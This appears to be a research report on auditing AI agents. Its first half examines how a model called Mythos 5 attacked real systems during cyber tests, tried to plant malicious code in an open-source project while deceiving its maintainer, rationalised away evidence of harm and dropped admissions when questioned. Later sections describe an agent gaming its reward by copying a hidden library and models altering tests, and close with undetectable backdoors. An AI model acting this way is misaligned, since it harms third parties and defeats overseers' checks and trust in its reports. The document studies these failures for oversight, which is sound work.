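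In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is also called scaffolding). On this account, Mythos 5 mistook real systems for part of the exercise, arguably with good reason, and did what the exercise asked. The model's reasoning seemed to support this. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. Even so, Anthropic said the lengths the model went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

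The right remedy depends on whether that belief was sincere. If it was, the remedy is mostly to seal the test environments and tell models the truth about them. If Mythos 5 would have gone ahead without it, sealing the environments only removes the opportunity, and the model may behave just as badly elsewhere.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, summed up the company's argument as a defence based on what Claude believed. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported unauthorised actions by the same model in its own tests, but was more careful about what the model believed. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

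On 9 September, Anthropic said that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now blamed the model's biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and its recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The older explanation persists in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), which reports both faults but still describes a model that believed the information it got from a faulty environment.

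### Reading what the model wrote

The researchers relied mainly on reading the model's actions and chain of thought. They noted how it interpreted each tool result and found only three cases where it clearly took the result as a sign of the real internet. In one, it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about a website's defences, then reversed that conclusion in the next step.

They then showed the same results, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had treated about 1% as signs of a real system and 72% as part of the simulation, and had ignored the question for the remaining 27%. The 1% was three cases, which implies a total of roughly 270 results, so the comparison apparently left out most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions. Mythos 5 could evidently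 recognise the signs, but something in the run made it read them differently.

Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the original model had a prompt saying that it had no internet access and the fresh copies didn't. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence that the network was simulated, and a typical result was four times as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. One such result would lower that confidence only to about 96%, but five would lower it to about 9% if each were independent evidence. The model saw far more than five. The results weren't independent, since a very careful simulation would get them all right, but a model that weighed them fairly should still have become less sure as it saw more of them.

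It would also help to know how often fresh copies say "real" when shown results from a simulated network. If they say it half the time, the 79% is much less impressive.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan led it to do things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as looking for money. In five places it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Anthropic thinks these remarks may show indifference, but the model made none of them while considering a harmful action, and an agent choosing a harmless technical step might reasonably say the same.

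Outsiders can also read the transcript, because the company published it. Inc. Russia reports that it runs to 1,022 pages, about 150 of which concern CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The data analyst Colin Fraser pointed out that the model spent much longer on these than on designing the attack. Somebody building a fake internet for an exercise would probably not include so many CAPTCHAs, so they were further evidence, which the model overlooked, that the internet was real. Those pages also show how much of the run went on chores that gave the model little reason to think about harm.

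### Interrupting the model with questions

Researchers can question a model about an old run by cutting the transcript at some point, adding a message from a human and sampling the model's reply. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Mythos 5 therefore became more confident that it was in a simulation while the evidence against this was growing.

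The share jumped back to about 40% near action 1,690, just after software had replaced the model's long history with a shorter one for the second time. The model now had a different account of its own work, but the internet was no more real than before. The first replacement, near action 870, had come just before the share fell to almost zero, so a shorter history doesn't always make the model more candid.

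When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The company thinks this suggests that the model holds back such concerns when talking to people. But promising secrecy also implies that there is something to confess. The researchers could test whether the wording is producing the admissions by asking the same private question in a harmless run and checking whether admissions double there too.

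At one point the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. It had received no new evidence, only a question that made the 5% estimate hard to reconcile with continuing. In all the cases where the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time.

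Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's belief. That is slightly overstated, because people honestly revise their estimates when challenged. These revisions look bad because they so often removed the reason to stop.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the network was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The researchers tested this by resampling from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. At each point they added signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated the tool results.

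At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with the added signs, compared with about 11% without them. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

This is the best evidence against the July explanation, though a weaker version of that explanation could still be true. A model can write that a target might be real and still assign that a low probability. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went ahead with the original upload. (In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.) So its behavior did depend on its assessment of whether the host was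 real, but it stopped only when there was no doubt. That is the wrong standard for a harmful action, because a model that is unsure whether a target is real should check before acting.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent item in its context, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

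Resampling gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model had already written that the company was real, and adding more proof made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the added proof. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake was apparently about permission. An auditor who knew only that both models had attacked real systems could easily have recommended the same fix for both.

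### What the activations added

Anthropic then looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The most striking result came from the natural language autoencoder (NLA). The model had explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained none.

The template lens, which scores activations against single words, supported the same conclusion. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

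This evidence does not establish that the model secretly knew it was on the actual internet. One description said that a real payment page had loaded, but "real" could mean only that the page worked. NLAs also invent details, and the 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears when a model is in a true simulation. The words of doubt are weak evidence too, since a model could naturally write "perhaps" when deciding what kind of environment it is in, even if it is fairly confident.

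The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that these descriptions may only summarise the text rather than reveal a hidden motive, because the model really was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

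For these reasons the company calls the activation results inconclusive on their own. It gives them some weight because they agree with the questioning, where the model's confidence also looked unjustified. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the innocent explanations for the activation results were less plausible.

Of its four methods, Anthropic says it most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and activation tools don't depend on the model's account of itself, but their results are more open to interpretation and can change with small choices in setup.

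Written reasoning had misled the company in July, when the researchers took the model's statement that it was in a simulation as evidence of what it believed. In September they instead studied how the model arrived at that statement, including which evidence it mentioned, what it ignored and how quickly it dropped a doubt. A reader can check all of that against the tool results, whether or not the model was sincere.

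### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic had cited the case of an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, as one reason for cautious optimism. After its assigned target shut down, the model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised a real company and stopped by itself.

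The researchers resampled the model from the point where it had stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays, so the original run was probably lucky. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need roughly 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the same train of thought carried over between stretches, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

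The evidence did affect this model's behavior. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of stopping, from 5.5% to 14%. Some of that increase may be chance, but it suggests that inserting almost anything into a model's reasoning can change what it does next.

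The internal model was biased too, though less than Mythos 5. While deliberating, it took 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. It was also more willing to admit the bias, and did so at least partly every time. But it was accused of explaining away one side of the evidence and asked whether that was biased, which invites agreement.

When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This may be the most useful result, because a model that has no way to give up may look for another target.

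### A second incident with the same model

AISI's July tests let people outside Anthropic study similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with the model. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, but the attempt failed.

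Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to submit the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

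The model's arguments were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, from which the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. If the model had been honestly confused, it should also have made some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, but the researchers found none.

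Anthropic's replays of this incident suggest that the model was much easier to stop before the attack than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning before the attack cut the share of replays in which the model began it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted proof that the people were real. This fits the momentum effect in the PyPI run. It may also explain why AISI's 16 edits had so little effect, since the summary being edited already described a plan in progress.

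It is less clear how unusual Mythos 5 is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Those models started from Mythos 5's half-finished plan, which may have made them more likely to attack.

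### Looking for the cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without details of the training. Anthropic, which has those details, found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Milder versions, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 3.4% of the model's episodes early in training and about 2% late in training.

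In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. It was right about the simulation, since the websites were fake. The company suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic probably made things worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without early exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Its employees found this version more usable than one trained with the exercises, but Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued with more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model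 scored about 4.1.

Biased reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the recklessness, though. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same test. But when the company recreated the hacking exercises in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and none of the other models exceeded 39%. The comparison is imperfect, because the tests used different scenarios and older models may be less able to carry out such actions.

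### How far others can check the findings

Anthropic was studying its own model with its own tools. The September account is harsher than the July one and admits a mistake in training, which counts in its favour. But a developer has reason to prefer to find faults it already knows how to fix, and Anthropic concludes that current training methods can probably fix these.

Language models graded most of the replays and answers, and the researchers couldn't check them all by hand. The company therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. In one experiment, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment in about 45% of unedited replays from action 67. In another experiment that started from the same action, it went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time. The experiments scored different things, so both figures may be right, but neither is a general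 rate at which the model would attack.

The replays have other weaknesses. Most begin partway through a run, so the model may be continuing earlier misbehaviour that it would have avoided in a fresh start. The longer ones rely on simulated tool results. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a recognised simulation as important evidence, since some models also write that they are in a simulation during real use.

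Anyone can repeat the count of passages in the published PyPI transcript. Resampling Mythos 5 is harder because only selected partners have access to the model. Reading its activations requires the weights. METR's investigation should be able to go further. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing letting METR sample from the models involved. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

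## Auditing code written by AI

Agents also leave behind code, which is in some ways much easier to audit than the model that wrote it. Auditors can read it line by line, run it on a copy of the data, change one condition and run it again. The same program normally gives the same result for the same input. But as with the library's merging script, the code shows only what it does. Auditors who want to know why the agent wrote it that way still have to go back to the transcript and the model.

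Auditors can usually find the faulty lines fairly quickly after a complaint, because they can work backwards from the wrong result. Faults that nobody has complained about yet are much harder to find, because AI agents now write far more code than people can read.

### More code than people can read

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code, meaning code added to the company's main programs, at more than 80% in May. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that its engineers review that code (The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*).

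Most other companies report a smaller share of AI-written code. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by* lists more than 65% at Snap, 60% at Airbnb and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations in early 2026, and their estimates averaged about 30%.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. When Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI had written about 50% of merged lines across the whole company.

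For an auditor, the amount of code matters more than the share. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, the average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. (A few engineers running large numbers of agents could have pulled up that average.)

As an invented example, suppose an engineer in 2024 added 100 lines of code a day and a careful colleague could read 200 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's work would take half an hour. At eight times the volume it would take four hours, and at 45 times, 22.5 hours. A colleague who set aside two hours a day would get through about 9% of the code at the highest volume. Some of the new code is probably repetitive and needs less care, but a reviewer has to look at it to know which parts.

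### What human reviewers do

On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, developers and agents propose changes as pull requests, which other people can comment on before the project accepts them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests written by agents, using the public dataset described in *AIDev* (2026). About 61% had no recorded review. Many of the others were reviewed only by AI tools, and a person visibly took part in 16% of the total.

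That makes people look more careless about agents' code than they are. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in both kinds about equally often.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
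| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The low overall figure therefore seems to come mostly from projects that review very little. But people also commented differently on agents' work. In the shared projects, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Some of the remaining comments only say thanks. On the other hand, a developer may read an agent's code carefully without commenting, so the absence of comments doesn't prove that nobody read it.

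Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how much attention reviewed code received in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share with a human review stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of that level.

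Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Combined with the fall in comments per line, this very roughly suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on almost three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer problems, although the fall was large even where there was no sign of AI use.

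Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people as well as the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. No leading developer has such a rule, as far as Bodkin and colleagues know, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. The rule would also help with later audits, since at least one person could explain what the code was supposed to do.

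### Security flaws and static analysis

Counts of reviews and comments don't show how many flaws the reviewers found, but AI-written code contains plenty. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which about half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly were still open to attack. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 files labelled as AI-written on GitHub, where 12.1% of the Python files had at least one recognised type of weakness. BaxBench tests whole programs and the GitHub study examined single files, which helps explain the gap between the figures.

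It is less clear whether AI writes less secure code than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI-written code was simpler but had more high-risk security flaws. The models it tested are now old. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests by five coding agents and found signs of one common mistake, leaving passwords or keys in the code, in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, although the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. People may also give agents different work from what they do themselves, so *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) recommends comparing people and AI on identical tasks.

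People may also trust AI-written code too much. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes an experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer with the same confidence will probably check the code less carefully. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that when review was shallow, flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files.

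Static analysis can help when there are too few people to read all the code. A static analyser searches code for known kinds of weakness without running it, and takes little enough effort to use on everything. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran one called Semgrep on 675 pull requests by agents. It flagged problems in 11.1% of the accepted pull requests written by the agent Cursor. Some of these may be false alarms, but others are probably real flaws that the reviewers missed.

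A clean result from a static analyser is weak evidence that code is safe. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a logic-solving program to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code had security flaws, and CodeQL, a widely used analyser, missed the flaws in all 90. The test may have been unusually hard for CodeQL, because the flaws were of a kind that the logic-solving program was good at proving.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

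Tests run the code and check that it gives the right results. They can catch mistakes that nobody would notice by reading, but only in the cases they include.

Suppose the library had tested its script on 1,000 members picked at random from its 40,000, and that the full list had 20 pairs of twins. The mistake would show up only if both twins from some pair were in the sample. The chance of that is

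1 − (1 − (1,000/40,000) × (999/39,999))²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. A tester could add a pair of twins on purpose, but a tester who had thought of twins would probably have told the agent about them in the first place. BaxBench's server programs have the same problem, since they pass tests of what the program should do and fail when somebody tries to make it do something else.

If a trusted program already does the same job, testers can compare its results with the new program's on as many inputs as they like, without working out the right answers by hand. The library could have run its previous clean-up procedure on the same table and looked at the entries that only the new script removed.

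OpenAI set up a comparison of this kind in training. It asked an agent to recreate a software library, a collection of code that other programs use, without seeing the original. The agent could feed inputs to the hidden original and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. Instead, it got round the restrictions and copied the original exactly into its submission. It was rewarded for this, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI discovered it only later, when it reviewed the models' reasoning in old training runs.

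More tests would not have exposed the copied code, because it was the original and so gave the right output for every possible input. The submission was wrong only because the agent had not done what OpenAI asked, and a test of outputs can't detect that. Comparing the text of the two programs would have exposed the copy immediately, and it would have taken almost no effort because OpenAI had the original. But whoever chooses a check like that has to have a particular kind of cheating in mind.

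NIST, the US standards agency, cites a similar observation by the evaluator METR that models often raised their scores by altering tests or obtaining the answers used to check their work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study this behaviour, lets the agent open and edit every file in its working folder, including the tests. If an agent had this kind of access, auditors should rerun its code against a clean copy of the tests and some new tests it has never seen.

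OpenAI notes that the boundary between cheating and an acceptable shortcut is hard to draw, because people often want an agent to find a shortcut. For example, a company that only needed a working copy of a program it already owned would be happy for an agent to copy it. Auditors therefore need the original instructions as well as the code to decide whether an agent cheated.

### AI models as code reviewers

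Another model now reviews most of the code that people have no time to read. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. When the company ran it on older code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a useful gain, since all of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

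Results were much better in *CyberDual* (2026), where AI models planted exploitable flaws in changes to real software and other models reviewed the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the working attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%. In most of the cases GPT-6-Sol missed, it rejected the change but then repaired the wrong part of the code and left the flaw in place. An auditor who found that rejection in the records could easily assume the reviewer had fixed the flaw.

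Reviewers did better when they ran the code. On one type of attack, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of cases when it only read the change and 94% when it ran the code. The most promising sign was a reviewer writing its own test input. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, and they passed in most of the missed cases where reviewers ran them. Part of the difference may be because a reviewer that already suspects something is more likely to test it.

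Other tests show that a reviewer's success depends heavily on what it has to find. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. The models found only 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. These models were older than the ones in *CyberDual*. Human reviewers also raise questions of design and taste, which a model could reasonably leave out, while an attack that works is a much clearer target.

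*Broken by Default* also asked models to review 89 pieces of flawed code they had written, and the models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. So they often knew about a type of flaw and introduced it anyway, which suggests that a separate review is worthwhile even when the same model does it. But all 89 pieces were flawed, so the test can't show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code.

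A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *CyberDual*, the two Claude models tended to miss the same attacks of one type, but for another type, even a second Claude reviewer caught some that the first had missed. Fewer than 3% of the attacks got past every review.

### Records of who or what wrote the code

Once auditors find a bad line of code, they need to know where it came from. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, stores the account that submitted each one. If a developer submits code written by an AI agent, the developer's name may be the only one in the record.

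Many agents add a marker to their changes. Amplifying (2026) counted these markers in August and found Claude Code's on 18% of the 600 most recent public pull requests. The true share must be higher, because developers often combine several changes before merging, which removes the marker. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, and treat this as a minimum.

Even carefully prepared datasets contain mistakes. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from the supposedly human-written group because agents had created them, and kept 5,574 for their comparison.

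When there is no marker, researchers can try to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. *AI Code in the Wild* did this for the 1,000 most prominent GitHub projects and more than 7,000 changes linked to known security flaws. Its detector was designed to avoid labelling human code as AI-written, so it may miss a lot of AI-written code. From 2022 to 2025, AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. The study also found almost identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, apparently because their developers had used the same models. An auditor who finds one of these passages has good reason to search for it in other projects.

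A marker or a detector can show that AI was involved, but an auditor who wants to know why the agent wrote a line needs the transcript of the run that produced it. Operators could store a link from each change to its transcript, along with the exact model version and the name of whoever approved the change. The library's auditors could then go from the merging script to the agent's reasoning about surnames and birth dates. If the developer later found that this model version often ignored first names, customers could also look up everything else that version had written for them.

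### A proof that nobody has read

In formal mathematics, people can rely on AI-written code without reading it or knowing why the model wrote it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 40 working years to read it. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

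They could do this so quickly because checking a proof is much easier than finding or understanding one. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, under fixed rules, from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. The purpose of a step doesn't affect the check. If every step passes, the conclusion is true, given the axioms.

The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. According to Mint, two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have also been proved unable to accept a false proof. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the proof.

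Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested asking about any such proof: whether it has the right statement, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. A person has to answer the first question, software can answer the second and third, and having several checkers makes such an exploit unlikely.

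For the Riemann hypothesis, that was fairly easy. The hypothesis says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2,

where ζ is a particular function of complex numbers. The formal version fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, as part of a project to add this area of mathematics to Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about primes, which is some evidence that its definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. So nobody could have made the proof easier by quietly changing the question.

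The OpenAI agent's trick would be harmless here, because the Riemann hypothesis would still be true if Claude had copied the whole proof. The checkers' results don't depend on Claude's honesty or its reasons. The checkers ran on an exported version of the proof, which kept them separate from any malicious code in the original files. But checking the proof doesn't explain it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, considers the proof extremely likely to be correct and says that no human understands it yet.

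Proofs like this used to take far too much work for most purposes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to translate a 166-page proof by OpenAI into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate rests on a rule of thumb for textbooks and a guess that research papers take 20 times as much work, and hours of human work aren't the same as hours of computing. Even so, such proofs now clearly take people far less work.

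Programmers can write proofs about ordinary software in the same way, but they first need a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. Writing one is harder than it sounds. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the result be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof of this would pass every checker. The specification must also require the result to contain the same numbers as the original list, each the same number of times.

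With both conditions, sorting has a complete specification in two sentences. Most software has no such specification, because what people want from it depends on facts and preferences that nobody has written down, and they often change their minds when they see the result. An AI model can draft a specification, but somebody has to check it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof reduces the human job to confirming that the formal statement is the one people meant.

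At the library, an agent could have proved that its script merges two entries exactly when they share a surname, an address and a date of birth. Even with a correct proof, the twin would still have lost her card. The library wanted to merge two entries exactly when they belong to the same person, and nobody can state that condition precisely using only the columns in the table. Adding first names to the rule would have kept the twins' entries separate, but it would also have left real duplicates unmerged when someone had misspelled a first name.

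The library could still have specified a narrower property, such as that the script must never delete an entry without saving a copy that staff can restore. That property is easy to state and probably not hard to prove. It would have guaranteed that staff could undo the mistake, though it would not have prevented it.

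## What inspection cannot settle in general

A programmer could probably prove that the library's script never deletes an entry without saving a copy, because the script is short and the property is narrow. Auditors would much rather have a tool that answers such questions about any program or model. Mathematicians have proved that some tools of this kind can't exist, but each proof has conditions that ordinary AI systems often don't meet.

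### No checker works for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends on what the program does rather than how its code is worded. For example, no software can always tell whether a program will ever delete anything, although it can easily check whether the program contains the word "delete".

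Suppose a library has a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the membership table. A technician takes a program, P, that has no access to the table, and writes a new program that runs P and then deletes the table. The new program deletes the table exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

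Programmers can still verify many particular programs. A checker can also answer "don't know", or reject every program that might delete the table, in which case the library would have to do without some harmless programs.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent auditors from reconstructing a finished run, because the run has ended and its record is finite. It matters more when they ask what else the system might do. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model by itself, because a model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, and auditors could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many. A model that accepts at most 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. An agent that can write programs and store files is closer to the unlimited programs in Rice's proof.

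### Clean source code and an altered program

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions. The compiler is itself the output of an earlier compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why this matters to anyone who relies on reading code.

Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the Unix login program, and adds the code that does this to every new version of itself. Once the compiler is in use, its maker can delete that code from the source, and someone who reads every line of both programs' source will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

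Ken Thompson showed that reading a compiler's source code is not enough to detect a hidden alteration in the compiler, but David A. Wheeler later worked out a test that can detect one. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden alteration.

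An AI model's training code and data are a bit like source code, and its weights are like machine instructions. Wheeler's test would be much harder to apply to a large model, because repeating its training is extremely expensive and tiny differences in the order of the hardware's calculations usually prevent an exact match.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor using the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The bank can test the model on thousands of ordinary applications without finding the backdoor, because the altered ones almost never occur by chance.

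Let M be a model that the contractor trained honestly and M′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(M′) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]| is negligible.

No test that runs in a reasonable time flags backdoored models noticeably more often than models without a backdoor. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

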